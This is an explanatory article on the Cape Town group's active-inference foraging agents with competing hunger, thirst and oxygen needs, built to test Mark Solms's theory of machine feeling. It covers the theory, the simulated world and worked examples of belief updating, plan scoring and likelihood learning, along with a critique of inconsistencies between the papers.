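# Active-inference agents with several competing needs, built to test artificial feeling

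## The Cape Town project and the ideas behind it

Active inference is a theory of how living things perceive and act, and engineers can also use it to build artificial agents. Such an agent has a probabilistic model of its body and surroundings. It uses noisy signals to infer the probable state of both, then chooses the actions most likely to bring about the signals it prefers. A group at the University of Cape Town (UCT) uses the theory to build small simulated agents with several bodily needs, including hunger, thirst and the need for oxygen. Food does not relieve thirst, and the agent cannot breathe while it drinks, so it must repeatedly choose which need to meet first. If it gets too hungry or thirsty, it dies and the run ends.

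Mark Solms, the neuropsychologist who leads the group, uses the agents to test a philosophical idea. He holds that feeling is how a creature ranks its needs when it is unsure how to meet them, and that a machine with the same mechanism would also feel something.

### People, money and papers

Solms's main partner is Jonathan Shock of UCT's mathematics department, and they are joint senior authors on the group's two recent experimental papers. St John Grimbly, also at UCT, is first author on both. Bruce Bassett and Benjamin Rosman work on the project from the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg. Rowan Hodson and Ryan Smith work on it from the Laureate Institute for Brain Research in Tulsa, Oklahoma, and Charel van Hoof from Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands.

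The public record starts in February 2023, when Bracher (2023) reported in *The matter of consciousness* a grant of R1.9 million from the Oppenheimer Memorial Trust, a South African charity. The theoretical groundwork dates from 2018, when Solms and Karl Friston, the neuroscientist most closely associated with active inference, recast the function of feeling as a set of algorithms. The original plan was for an agent that had to find energy, avoid structural damage and rest. Bracher and Tomes (2023) repeated that plan in August in *Esteemed Oppenheimer Memorial Trust grant for UCT Neuroscience Institute's Mark Solms*, and reported Solms's view that the question of how physical processes cause experience "must be answerable by ordinary natural-scientific means".

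The needs had already changed when the first paper appeared that same month. In *Sophisticated Learning*, Hodson, Bassett and colleagues (2023) presented a planning algorithm and tested it on an agent that foraged for food, water and sleep, whose locations changed with hidden seasons. The agent had exact information about its hunger, thirst and tiredness. In a footnote, they mentioned uncertain needs as a possible direction for future work, which the group pursued in its 2026 experiments.

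Three papers followed in 2026. In August, Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues tested, in *Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent*, whether an agent with a limited capacity for sensing its own body survives better if it directs that capacity at its most urgent need. In September, Solms, Grimbly and colleagues argued in a case study, *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent*, that an agent with this kind of architecture may plausibly feel something, and discussed how anyone could tell. In October, Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues compared sharper sensing of an urgent need with a stronger desire for whatever relieves it, in *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation*.

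The two experimental papers report how long agents survive and what they learn, and make no claim about feeling. In the case-study paper, Solms and colleagues do argue about feeling, but they report no experimental results and only describe what they expect their agent to do. Smith co-authored both experimental papers but not the case-study paper. Solms and colleagues thank him in its acknowledgements for his intellectual contribution and add that he bears no responsibility for the conclusions.

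All three 2026 papers acknowledge funding from the Oppenheimer Memorial Trust and from Conscium Ltd, a company with an interest in testing machines for consciousness. In a podcast interview, PRISM's *Mark Solms* (2025), the presenter introduced Solms as an adviser to both Conscium and PRISM, the Partnership for Research Into Sentient Machines. Both experimental papers disclose the Conscium funding and declare no competing interests, and their declarations do not mention the advisory role. This matters little for experiments about survival on a grid, but it would matter more if the group announced that an agent had passed a test for feeling.

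Solms describes the agents as less intelligent than a zebrafish. He told PRISM he was therefore taken aback when his institute's bioethicists heard an early account of the work and were "terrified". He also said the team was building a virtual-reality version of the agents' world, in which human volunteers face similar choices and report what they feel. In a talk on the collaboration, *What can we learn about consciousness by studying AI*, Shock promised to cover "the problems of evaporating mysteries when you start to code".

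### What Solms claims about feeling

In the case-study paper, Solms and colleagues adopt the philosopher Thomas Nagel's definition of consciousness, under which a creature has conscious states if there is something it is like to be that creature. *Affect* is the technical word for states with a good or bad tone, such as hunger, pain, fear and relief. The group's most basic assumption is that affect is the fundamental form of consciousness. In their view, it evolved before other forms, and perception and thought become conscious only where affect is already present.

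Solms's evidence for this comes mostly from the brainstem. In the PRISM interview he pointed out that damage to about two cubic millimetres of the upper brainstem can reliably put a person into a coma. Cats without a cortex, and children born without one, still respond emotionally to events, though Solms granted that a sceptic could explain the children's responses as reflexes. Surgeons produce more intense and more varied feelings in patients by electrically stimulating the upper brainstem than by stimulating other parts of the brain. Apart from the anatomy, Solms argues that people can recognise a face or make a decision without being aware of doing so, but that they must be aware of a feeling to have it.

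The anatomical evidence concerns animals. To extend the argument to software, Solms needs the further premise that feeling is a function, and that any mechanism that performs this function is enough for feeling, whatever it is made of.

Solms and colleagues argue that the function of feeling is to help an animal adjust its actions when its surroundings no longer match those for which evolution prepared it. Most bodily regulation goes on without feeling. An overheated mammal sweats and pants, for example, and this usually cools it down. But in a burning building, they observe, automatic breathing stops working because the air holds too much carbon dioxide and too little oxygen. Animals with only reflexes would thrash about more or less at random, and a few would escape by luck. An animal that registers worsening air as bad and improving air as good can abandon a failing action before it is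 too late.

Solms and colleagues argue that a state that could do this job must have *valence*, meaning that it is good or bad for somebody. Lack of oxygen is bad for the animal in the building, but not for the universe. The state must also have a quality of its own, because meeting one need does not make up for neglecting another. Suppose an animal is at 8 out of 10 for overheating and 8 out of 10 for suffocation. If it added these into a total need of 16 out of 20, it could lower the total by moving away from the flames while it ran out of air. It therefore has to treat the two needs as different categories. Solms and colleagues suggest that this difference in category may be the evolutionary origin of the difference in how heat and suffocation feel, which is one of the steps that critics dispute. The agents do reduce everything to a single number when they choose between plans, as the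 researchers concede in a footnote to the case-study paper. The researchers reply that the model producing the number keeps the needs apart.

Finally, the state must be selective, since no creature can attend to everything at once. A lecturer may not notice a full bladder until the lecture ends and relief is within reach, unless the need becomes acute first. A creature feels a need when it is unsure how to meet that need and has to try something, while needs it can meet by routine stay unfelt. Together, these conditions define a feeling as a valenced, qualitatively distinct state that a system prioritizes over its other needs while it is uncertain how to satisfy them.

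If that is all a feeling is, somebody should be able to build one. Solms likes to quote the physicist Richard Feynman's maxim that he did not understand what he could not create. He told PRISM that if nobody can engineer such a system, his account of what causes feeling is wrong.

These are claims, and Solms and colleagues write that some of their philosophical assumptions are controversial, but that the argument of the case-study paper does not depend on them. That is easy to accept for the assumption that affect came first in evolution, but harder for the assumption that performing the function is enough for feeling, because their favourable verdict on the agent relies on it.

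### Active inference, with one thirsty agent

Grimbly and colleagues acknowledge that they could have studied competing needs with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to collect reward. They chose active inference partly because it already includes a quantity for how much to trust a signal, which they wanted to vary. The small example below uses invented numbers to introduce the vocabulary of active inference.

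A thirsty agent stands next to a tile that may hold water. Whether the tile holds water is a *hidden state*, a fact about the world that the agent cannot observe directly. The agent instead gets an *observation*, here a glint or no glint from the tile. Its thirst is also a hidden state, and the agent gets only a reading of it, which can be wrong. This sensing of one's own body is called *interoception*.

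To connect hidden states with observations the agent uses a *generative model*, which has four parts.

| Part | What it contains | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| A, the likelihood | How probable each observation is in each hidden state | A glint appears with probability 0.8 if the tile holds water and 0.2 if it is dry |
| B, the transitions | How hidden states change after each action | Drinking from a water tile relieves thirst; any other step deepens it |
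| C, the preferences | How desirable each observation is | The reading "quenched" ranks above the reading "parched" |
| D, the initial beliefs | How probable each hidden state is before any observation | Water 0.3, dry 0.7 |

The agent then observes a glint. It multiplies the initial probability of each state by the probability of a glint in that state, which gives 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 for water and 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 for dry. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.38, turns them back into probabilities. The agent's belief that the tile holds water has risen from 0.30 to about 0.63. This updated belief is called the *posterior*. Throughout this literature, "belief" means a probability distribution and does not imply a conscious believer.

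The agent then plans. A plan, which the papers call a *policy*, is a short sequence of actions, such as stepping onto the tile and drinking, or staying put. For each plan, the agent uses B to predict the future state of the tile and of its own thirst, and A to predict the readings it would then get. It compares these readings with C. Stepping over and drinking has a 63 per cent chance of bringing relief and staying put has none, so the first plan gets the better score. This score is the *expected free energy*, and lower is better. In its full form, the score also improves if a plan is expected to provide information, so a third plan, looking at the tile again before walking over, could score best if the walk were long and a mistake dangerous.

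Solms described *free energy* for PRISM, in deliberately rough terms, as average prediction error. Expected free energy is the same kind of quantity, calculated in advance for a plan.

Strictly speaking, C ranks observations. The agent in the example prefers a reading of "quenched", whether or not its body has enough water. This makes no difference as long as readings track the body, but when they don't, the agent will still pursue the reading it prefers.

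### Two quantities called precision

"Precision" in this field means something like confidence, and the word covers two different quantities in these agents.

One of them, *likelihood precision*, is the reliability of sensory evidence, and it belongs to A. Suppose the glint were a better clue, appearing with probability 0.95 over water and 0.05 over dry ground. By the same arithmetic, a glint would then raise the agent's belief in water from 0.30 to 0.89, compared with 0.63 for the poorer clue. If the clue were right only half the time, the belief would stay at 0.30 however often the tile glinted. In the Cape Town models, the evidence whose reliability varies comes from the body, and likelihood precision, written κ (kappa), is the probability that a reading gives the correct level of a need. In the main experiments, changing κ changes both how often the simulated body gives a correct reading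 and how much reliability the agent's model assigns to that reading.

The other quantity, *policy precision* (γ, gamma), controls how strongly the plans' scores affect the agent's choice. In these models, the probability of choosing a plan is proportional to exp(−γ × score). If drinking scores 1 and staying put scores 2, an agent with γ at 0 ignores the scores and picks either plan half the time. With γ at 1, it drinks 73 per cent of the time, and with γ at 16, it is almost certain to drink. Its beliefs are the same in all three cases, including how likely it thinks the tile is to hold water. Changing κ also affects the choice of plan, but it does so through A, which the agent uses to predict the readings each plan will bring.

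Both experimental papers vary κ and give every agent the same γ. (In the foraging paper, Grimbly and colleagues give γ as 16 in the main text but as 1 in the supplement for the runs they report.) In the case-study paper, however, Solms and colleagues describe the agent, in a passage they flag as anthropomorphic, as constantly asking itself two things: how confident it is that this is its most pressing need, and how confident it is that this plan will satisfy it. Confidence about the need depends on κ, while confidence about the plan depends on γ and on how far apart the plans' scores are. They say the agent's affect would be found in its fluctuating confidence that it is on course to survive, which sounds closer to confidence in plans than to the accuracy of a thirst reading. In the comparison paper, Grimbly and colleagues note that another research group has derived valence from the dynamics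 of policy precision rather than from the likelihood precision that they study. So an experiment can show that adjusting κ benefits an agent without testing the quantity most important to the theory of feeling.

### The Markov blanket

The last idea is about where the agent ends. A *Markov blanket* is a boundary made of two kinds of variables. Sensory variables carry influence inwards, active variables carry it outwards, and there is no other route between what lies inside and what lies outside. In terms of probability, inside and outside are independent once the state of the blanket is given:

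p(inside, outside | blanket) = p(inside | blanket) × p(outside | blanket)

The thirsty agent's true level of thirst affects its beliefs only through the readings it receives, and its beliefs affect its thirst only through the actions it takes. Someone who knew every reading and action would learn nothing more about the agent's true thirst by inspecting its beliefs.

In the Cape Town agents, the body is outside the blanket, along with the food and water. Only the generative model and the current beliefs are inside. Solms and colleagues explain that they built this division into the program. One part of the software simulates the body and the world and keeps their true values. At each time step, it sends the agent a list of observations and the agent returns an action, with no other exchange between them.

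The agent can therefore be wrong about itself. Its body may be close to death from thirst while its best estimate is that its needs are met. Solms and colleagues think this gap makes it appropriate to speak of a subjective point of view, because the estimate belongs to the agent and may differ from the facts. They argue that an agent with perfect access to its own condition would have no place for subjectivity. By that standard, the 2023 planning agent was not a candidate for feeling, however well it planned, because it knew its needs with certainty.

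But a blanket alone cannot be enough. Any program that deals with the world only through a sensor feed and a set of commands has this kind of boundary, and Solms and colleagues do not think that most AI systems have a point of view. They also require that the system have needs it must meet to continue existing, and that it be uncertain about how to meet them.

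## The simulated body and the world that sets its needs against each other

The program stores each need of a Cape Town agent as a whole number that counts what the body has left, so a hunger level of 10 out of 10 means a full stomach and 0 means starvation. It lowers the hunger and thirst levels at every time step, raises them when the agent eats or drinks, and ends the run when a vital level reaches zero. The program simulates nothing else about the body, so an agent with a hunger level of 1 moves as fast as one with a full stomach.

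The agent lives in AffectWorld, a grid of six by six tiles. A few tiles hold food or water and the rest are empty. At each step the agent moves one tile up, down, left or right, or stays where it is. The tiles stay the same for the whole episode, except in one experiment in which food can turn to poison.

The foraging paper of August 2026 and the comparison paper of October 2026 use different versions of this body and world.

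| | Foraging paper | Comparison paper |
|---|---|---|
| Hunger | Levels 0 to 5, loses 1 per step, lethal at 0 | Levels 0 to 10, loses 1 per step, lethal at 0 |
| Thirst | Levels 0 to 5, loses 1 per step, lethal at 0 | Levels 0 to 10, loses 1 per step, lethal at 0 |
| Oxygen | Levels 0 to 5, falls on water and recovers elsewhere, not lethal | Levels 0 to 6, loses 2 per step on water and regains 1 per step on land, lethal at 0 |
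| Fourth channel | Inert, with a constant signal | None |
| Eating and drinking | Automatic on reaching the tile | An optional action; a drink restores a third of the thirst range |
| Tiles | Two food, two water | One food, one water |
| Length of an episode | 60 steps | 120 steps |
| Survival score | Alive at step 60 or not | Share of the 120 steps completed |

The versions differ most in how they treat oxygen. In the August version, running out of oxygen only lowers the value an agent assigns to staying on the water, and does not kill it. Grimbly and colleagues wanted a need that would matter while the agent looked for water, without adding another cause of death. In practice, this need put little pressure on the agent because oxygen stayed nearly full for most of an episode. In the October version, an agent can drown while it drinks.

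The two papers describe the fourth channel differently. In the foraging paper, it is an inert control whose signal never changes and carries no information about any need, so an agent that attends to its most urgent need has no reason to pick it. In the comparison paper, Grimbly and colleagues call the same channel "sleep/fatigue" and say they removed it along with its tiles. Both descriptions would be right if the channel was left over from the 2023 planning agent, which needed sleep, and the group had switched it off by August.

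### How distance and water force a choice

Hunger and thirst compete for the agent's time, because it gets hungrier with every step it takes towards water. In the August version, a full stomach lasts only five steps. Suppose the agent has just eaten and the nearest water is two cells away. It can walk there, drink and walk back in four steps, reaching the food with one level left before it starves. If the water is three cells away, the round trip takes six steps and the agent starves before it gets back. To last all 60 steps, it therefore needs a food tile and a water tile no more than two cells apart, wherever it starts.

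*Surprise! Using Physiological Stress for Allostatic Regulation Under the Active Inference Framework* (2024) describes an agent with two needs, energy and company, and three actions: eat, play and explore. The agent dies if its energy reaches zero. Its world has no locations, but its needs still compete because a turn used to meet one can't be used to meet the other. In AffectWorld, what the agent gives up to meet a need also depends on where it is.

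The October version adds the conflict between drinking and breathing. The agent is submerged in water and loses two levels of oxygen per step there. A full supply is six levels, so its oxygen runs out on the third step. It can safely take two drinks in a row, and then it needs four steps on land to refill its oxygen.

An agent that did nothing but drink and breathe would barely keep up with its thirst. Two drinks restore two thirds of the thirst range, or about 6.7 levels, and the cycle of two steps in the water and four on land uses up six.

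The agent also has to eat. If the food is two cells from the water, the agent can get there and back while its oxygen recovers. If the food is four cells away, a round takes nine steps, two of them in the water. The agent's hydration drops nine levels per round and recovers fewer than seven, so it becomes thirstier with each round until it dies. It would run out of oxygen if it stayed in the water longer, and it can't skip the trip for food because a full stomach lasts only ten steps.

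### One difficult moment

Suppose an agent in the October version stands on dry land next to the water. Its levels are 7 out of 10 for hunger, 2 out of 10 for thirst and 2 out of 6 for oxygen. Thirst is the most depleted need, with 80 per cent of its range gone, against 67 per cent for oxygen and 30 per cent for hunger. The table shows the results of four courses of action, assuming a drink restores three levels.

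| What the agent does | Hunger | Thirst | Oxygen | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enters the water and drinks at once | 6 | 4 | 0 | It suffocates |
| Eats on a neighbouring food tile | Restored | 1 | 3 | It is alive, but the water is now two moves away and it dies of thirst on the next step |
| Waits two steps on land | 5 | 0 | 4 | It dies of thirst |
| Waits one step, then enters the water and drinks | 5 | 3 | 1 | It survives |

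If this agent always served its most depleted need, it would go into the water and die. It survives only if it puts off that need for exactly one step. Even that works only if the program adds the drink before it checks whether thirst has reached zero. Grimbly and colleagues do not specify the order, and if the check came first, the agent would die whatever it did.

The escape is also temporary. After its drink the agent has one level of oxygen and must leave the water, which brings it to hunger 4, thirst 2 and oxygen 2. Thirst and oxygen are back where they began, but hunger is three levels lower. The agent can do this once more before it is about to starve. It can break this cycle only if there is food right beside the water, where it can eat while its oxygen recovers.

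Grimbly and colleagues found that two needs were close to their lethal limits at the same time in only about 2 per cent of the steps taken by their baseline agent, which neither redirects its sensing nor changes its preferences. Most of the conflict in AffectWorld is milder and comes earlier, when the agent still has time to choose between food and water.

### Easy, medium and far layouts

A layout fixes where the agent starts and where the food and water are. In the foraging paper, Grimbly and colleagues sorted twelve layouts by the distance from the start to the farther of the two resources. This distance is one or two cells in the six easy layouts, three or four in the medium ones and six in the far ones.

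No agent survived on the far layouts, probably because the resources were out of reach. Hunger and thirst both start at 5 and fall by 1 per step, so the agent dies after five steps. It cannot move diagonally, so it needs at least six steps to reach a resource six cells away. If that distance is to the nearest tile of its kind, even a perfect planner with perfect knowledge of its body would die one step short. The fact that the planner looks only three steps ahead would then not be needed to explain the deaths.

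This conclusion holds only if the simulator used the printed range of 0 to 5, and it may not have. In the October version, the body has ten levels of hunger and thirst but reports them on a six-point scale, and in one supplementary run the group let both needs range up to 15. If the August simulator also had more levels than its six-point scale shows, an agent could reach the far tiles, and the failures would need another explanation.

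If the printed range is right, every agent scores zero on the far layouts, so those layouts give no information about which agent is better. Including them lowers all the survival rates and shrinks the differences between them, but leaves their ratios unchanged.

In the medium layouts, an agent can reach a resource four cells away with one level to spare, but must then find the other resource quickly. The agent that senses all its needs equally well never survived in these layouts. The agent that concentrates on its most urgent need must sometimes have survived in them, because its average over all the layouts is too high to come from the easy layouts alone.

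For the comparison paper, Grimbly and colleagues started with eleven layouts from an earlier task in which lack of oxygen could not kill the agent. They had chosen these layouts to distinguish a controller that follows urgency from one that ignores it. The set is therefore useful for seeing how such agents differ, but it is a poor guide to how large the difference would be in a typical world.

They then added 72 layouts, chosen without looking at any agent's results. No new layout was a rotation or mirror image of another or of the original eleven. This time they measured difficulty by letting the baseline agent forage, and divided the layouts into a hard, a middle and an easy third. On 51 of the 72, the baseline agent lasted ten of the episode's 120 steps (0.083), which is exactly how long an agent that starts full can last if it never eats, or never drinks. The baseline agent therefore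 seems to have died before reaching both resources on most of the new layouts.

The baseline agent lasted only ten steps on 51 of the 72 layouts. Because these layouts tied, Grimbly and colleagues had to rank them by their geometry, using travel distances and then a fixed code for the arrangement of tiles. The hard and middle thirds together hold only 48 layouts, so the easy third also includes some of the tied ones.

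Some of the new layouts may be impossible to survive for 120 steps, since an agent slowly dies of thirst when food and water are four cells apart. These layouts can still separate better agents from worse ones, because the October score counts how long each agent survives. Under the August score, an agent that died at step 59 scored the same as one that died at step 5.

### What the simulator hides from the agent

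Because of the Markov blanket, the agent knows its body and world only through observations. In the October version, it observes its position, a cue about what is on the current tile, and one reading for each need. The position is always correct, and the cue is correct 95 per cent of the time. Each need reading is correct 65 per cent of the time when the agent spreads its precision evenly.

A correct reading can still be imprecise. Thirst has eleven possible levels, counting zero, but only six possible readings, so neighbouring levels such as 2 and 3 share a reading. In the example above, the agent could not tell from a correct thirst reading whether it could safely wait one step or two. The August version has six levels and six readings, so a correct reading identifies the level.

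The blanket amounts to a few lines of code. In a typical example from the documentation of pymdp, the active-inference software whose default settings Grimbly and colleagues cite, the program passes observations from the environment to the agent and actions from the agent to the environment. AffectWorld may have its own code for this, but Solms and colleagues describe the same form of exchange.

The developers of pymdp loosely modelled this arrangement on OpenAI Gym, a standard toolkit for training agents by reward. In engineering terms, then, the blanket is the usual interface between a game and a program that plays it. Solms and colleagues acknowledge that in many ways their agent is not so different from any agent that learns to play a computer game.

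In a newer version of pymdp, the environment returns its true state along with the observation, and the surrounding program must pass only the observation to the agent. The programmer could give the agent the true state by passing it one more variable, whereas an animal's ignorance of its own blood sugar has physical causes. Solms and colleagues can reply that only the information an agent has matters, whatever the reason it lacks the rest.

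In the main experiments of both 2026 papers, the agent's belief about its most urgent need affects the simulator by determining which need the body will report more accurately. It does not alter the hunger or thirst itself. Solms and colleagues leave this signal out of their description of the blanket, where they write that the agent returns only its action to the simulator. The blanket remains intact if the signal is treated as a second kind of action, comparable to turning one's eyes towards something, but incoming observations and outgoing movements are not all that crosses the boundary.

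More seriously, the blanket may conceal less than it appears to. It hides the current levels of the needs, but the agents' models include the rules by which those levels change. Hunger falls by exactly one level per step, and the October agent always knows its position and has a correct map of the food and water. If it also knew that it had started with a full stomach, it could track its hunger without any readings by counting the steps since its last meal.

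One of Grimbly and colleagues' agents wants food and water more strongly when it believes it is hungrier or thirstier. In an October test, they let its true hunger and thirst, rather than its beliefs about them, set how strongly it wanted food and water, which bypassed the blanket. Its survival did not change on any of the eleven original layouts. They also report in the foraging paper that the agent's beliefs about its body stayed well matched to its true needs. The agent can be mistaken about its own body, as Solms's theory requires, but in the October test its mistakes about hunger and thirst were too small or too rare to affect how long it lived.

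## How the agent forms beliefs, plans and learns

At every time step, an agent in AffectWorld receives its readings, updates its beliefs about its needs, scores every plan of three actions, draws an action and revises its model of what the readings mean. Da Costa, Parr and colleagues (2020) describe the general form of this cycle in *Active Inference on Discrete State-Spaces*, and Grimbly and colleagues cite the paper for the model and learning rule of their October agents.

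### What the agent knows at the start

Every agent starts with a fixed model (B) of how its body changes. Grimbly and colleagues justify this in the foraging paper by comparing the model with what an animal knows about its body from experience and proprioception, the sense of its own posture and movement.

The October agents also start with a map of the food and water, so they only have to learn the likelihood (A) for their needs, which is how often each reading occurs at each need level. The August agents have to learn this and the likelihood for what they observe on the grid, so they start without a reliable map. Only an August agent, therefore, can starve without ever having known where to eat.

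Agents keep what they have learned when they die. An agent that starves in its first episode starts the second fully fed and with a slightly better model. A run consists of 100 episodes on one layout in the August experiments, and 20 episodes in the main October experiments.

### Updating a belief about thirst

Suppose an August agent believes that its thirst level is 4 out of 5 with probability 0.7 and 3 with probability 0.3. It takes one step over dry land. B lowers each level by one, so before any new reading arrives, the agent expects a level of 3 with probability 0.7 and 2 with probability 0.3.

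The new thirst reading is 2. If the agent spreads its precision evenly, a reading is correct with probability 0.65, and each of the five wrong readings has probability 0.07. The same steps as in the glint example give 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.195 for level 2 and 0.7 × 0.07 = 0.049 for level 3. Dividing each by their sum, 0.244, gives 0.80 and 0.20, so after this one reading the agent thinks level 2 is more likely, whereas before it favored level 3.

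In general, the agent's belief q about the current state s, after action u and observation o, is

q(s now) ∝ P(o | s now) × Σ P(s now | s before, u) q(s before)

where the sum runs over all the states the agent might have been in before.

Active inference describes this update as minimising *variational free energy*, F = E[ln q(s) − ln P(o, s)], where E is an average over the agent's belief q. If the thirsty agent ignored the reading and kept its prediction of 0.7 and 0.3, F would be 1.99. At the posterior of 0.80 and 0.20, F reaches its lowest possible value, 1.41. This minimum equals −ln 0.244, the *surprise* of the reading, which is larger for less probable readings. Da Costa and colleagues add in a footnote that a surprising observation in this sense does not mean the agent consciously experiences surprise.

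With two possible levels, a reader can find the minimum by hand. The October agents, which have beliefs about their position and three needs, find it by fixed-point iteration, adjusting those beliefs repeatedly until they stop changing.

### Scoring two plans by hand

The August agent has five actions, so it has 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 possible three-step plans. If the October agent can take each of these actions with or without its optional interaction, it has ten actions and 1,000 possible plans. The program scores every plan at each step.

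In the comparison paper, Grimbly and colleagues write the expected free energy, G, as

G(π) = D_KL[Q(o | π) ‖ P_C(o)] + E[H[P(o | s)]]

where π is the plan, Q(o | π) is the distribution of readings the agent predicts under that plan, and P_C is the distribution it prefers. The first term is the *risk*. It measures how far the predicted readings are from the preferred ones, and it is zero if they match exactly. The second term is the *ambiguity*. H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, so ambiguity is high when a plan leads to states whose readings are unreliable.

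The thirsty agent from the glint example believes with probability 0.63 that the next tile holds water. Suppose its thirst readings are correct 80 per cent of the time, and its preferences give 0.9 to the reading "quenched" and 0.1 to "parched". To keep the arithmetic short, the table scores only the reading at the end of each plan.

| | Step over and drink | Stay put |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted state | Quenched 0.63, parched 0.37 | Parched 1 |
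| Predicted chance of reading "quenched" | 0.63 × 0.8 + 0.37 × 0.2 = 0.578 | 0.2 |
| Risk | 0.578 ln(0.578/0.9) + 0.422 ln(0.422/0.1) = 0.35 | 0.2 ln(0.2/0.9) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.1) = 1.36 |
| Ambiguity | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| G | 0.85 | 1.86 |

Drinking has the lower score, so it is the better plan. Ambiguity does not affect the choice, because this agent's readings are equally unreliable whether it is quenched or parched. The same holds in AffectWorld for the true need readings, which are equally noisy at every level.

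G can also be split in another way. The risk equals −H[Q(o | π)] − E[ln P_C(o)], so adding the ambiguity and reversing the sign gives

−G(π) = E[ln P_C(o)] + (H[Q(o | π)] − E[H[P(o | s)]])

The first term on the right is the *expected utility*, or how desirable the agent expects its readings to be. The difference in brackets is the *information gain*, or how much the agent expects the readings to reduce its uncertainty about the hidden state. For drinking, the expected utility is −1.03 and the information gain is 0.18, which add up to −0.85. For staying put, the expected utility is −1.86, and the information gain is 0 because the agent is certain it would remain parched.

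In the October world, the information gain term has little effect. The agent already knows the map and its position, and it receives need readings wherever it goes, so it can't get a more accurate reading of its thirst by moving. The term may even count slightly against eating, because after a meal that fills the stomach completely, the agent knows its hunger level and the next hunger reading has no uncertainty left to remove.

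### Which score the experiments used

The value of γ in the rule for choosing a plan, P(π) ∝ exp(−γG(π)), matters more with 125 plans than with two. Suppose one of the August agent's 125 plans scores 1 better than all the others, which tie. With γ at 16, the agent picks the best plan more than 99.99 per cent of the time. With γ at 1, it picks that plan only about 2 per cent of the time, because the other 124 plans are together far more probable. Choosing another plan need not mean taking a wrong step, since many plans share a first action and the agent plans again at the next step. If the best plan led by 10 instead of 1, the agent would choose it 99 per cent of the time even with γ at 1.

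This is why it matters whether the August agents used the γ of 16 in the foraging paper's main text or the γ of 1 in its supplement. The two parts also differ on the score. Grimbly and colleagues give the full score, with risk and ambiguity, in the main text, but state in the supplement that they switched off the information gain for the reported runs and left γ at their planning software's default of 1. Both accounts appear in the same document because the group first published the main text as a conference paper, then reproduced it unchanged with the supplement added. The supplement is the better guide to the results because it describes the actual runs.

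| | August agents, main text | August agents, supplement | October agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Risk plus ambiguity | Expected utility alone | Risk plus ambiguity |
| Information gain about hidden states | Included | Switched off | Included |
| Information gain about the model | Not included | Not included | Not included |
| γ | 16 | 1 | 1 |

Without the information gain, the score for drinking in the example rises from 0.85 to 1.03, while staying put remains at 1.86. Drinking still ranks ahead of staying put, but removing the information gain can change the ranking of other plans. A plan with a fully predictable result and a score of 0.95 would rank below drinking with the information gain included and above it without.

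Grimbly and colleagues point out that all the August agents used the same γ, so comparisons between them remain fair. But the change does affect what kind of agent they were comparing. The main text describes an agent that tries to keep its observations informative, whereas the agent in the reported runs gave information no value of its own. This also limits what its behaviour can show about a theory in which uncertainty is central. The agent had to learn the map but had no curiosity about unexplored tiles. It probably found much of its food by chance, and a γ of 1 leaves more to chance than a γ of 16.

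The October agents value information about hidden states, but not information that would improve their model. Grimbly and colleagues write that "no agent chooses actions in order to improve its body model".

### Learning what the readings mean

All the agents in the 2026 experiments learn their likelihoods by counting. For each need level, the agent has a row of six counts, one for each possible reading. It estimates the probability of a reading at that level by dividing the reading's count by the row's total. The counts are the parameters of a *Dirichlet distribution*, a probability distribution over sets of probabilities, so they record how sure the agent is as well as its best estimate. Counts of 1 and 1 give the same estimate as counts of 100 and 100, but one more observation changes the estimate far more when the counts are small.

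After each observation, the agent adds to the counts according to the rule

a ← a + η (o ⊗ q(s))

Here a is the table of counts and η is the learning rate, which is 1 in the October experiments. The symbol ⊗ means that the agent divides the observation among the need levels in proportion to its belief in each.

The agent that read 2 on its thirst channel can now learn from the reading. Suppose it has never learned anything about levels 2 and 3, so each of their counts is still at the starting value of 0.1 and each reading has a probability of 0.1/0.6, or 0.17. The agent believes in level 2 with probability 0.80 and in level 3 with probability 0.20. It therefore adds 0.80 to the count for reading 2 at level 2, and 0.20 to the count for the same reading at level 3. Its estimates become

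- 0.90/1.40 = 0.64 for reading 2 at level 2
- 0.30/0.80 = 0.38 for reading 2 at level 3

The first estimate moved close to its true value of 0.65 after a single observation. The second moved away from its true value of 0.07 because the agent attributed part of the observation to a level it was probably not at. More observations would normally correct this, as long as the agent's beliefs about its level are mostly right.

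The starting count, α₀, determines how easily observations change the agent's beliefs. If it were 10 instead of 0.1, the same observation would move the estimate for level 2 only from 0.17 to 0.18. The August experiments tested values from 0.001 to 100.

An agent that relied only on its counts would need to know its thirst to learn what its readings mean, but it would have to infer its thirst from those same readings. With the fixed model of the body, the agent can instead estimate its thirst by counting steps and use that estimate to interpret the readings. The agents also have the precision κ, which directly sets the reliability of each channel. Grimbly and colleagues give one formula for the likelihood set by κ and another for the counts, but neither 2026 experimental paper explains how the program combines them when the agent updates its beliefs.

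This also matters for the October score. If the planner uses the learned probabilities, a need level the agent has never visited counts as completely ambiguous, with an entropy of 1.79, compared with 1.21 for a level whose readings the agent has learned to be 65 per cent reliable. The agent would then have a small incentive to avoid unfamiliar levels, whereas an agent that valued information about its model would have a reason to visit them.

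In one easy layout in the August experiments, an agent with evenly spread precision and a true model of the world survived when it planned four steps ahead, but not when it planned three. When it had to learn its model, it did not survive even with four steps. Grimbly and colleagues ran the four-step agents with only one random seed for ten episodes, and they treat the result as descriptive.

### An earlier agent that planned in order to learn

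The 2026 agents compare fixed lists of actions. They can revise a plan after seeing what happens, but they score each plan as if it could not be revised. Nuijten and de Vries (2026), in *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors*, illustrate the effect with a short route on which an obstacle blocks either the left or the right passage. A planner with fixed lists rates both "enter, then left" and "enter, then right" as risky. A planner that can consider "enter, then take whichever passage is open" rates the short route as safe.

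In *Sophisticated Inference* (2020), Friston, Da Costa and colleagues made this possible by replacing the lists with a search tree. For each action, the planner considers the observations that might follow and updates its beliefs as if each had occurred. It then considers the next action from those beliefs, and so on to the end of its horizon. An action's score is its immediate expected free energy plus the expected score of what follows. Because the tree grows quickly, the planner drops unlikely and unpromising branches.

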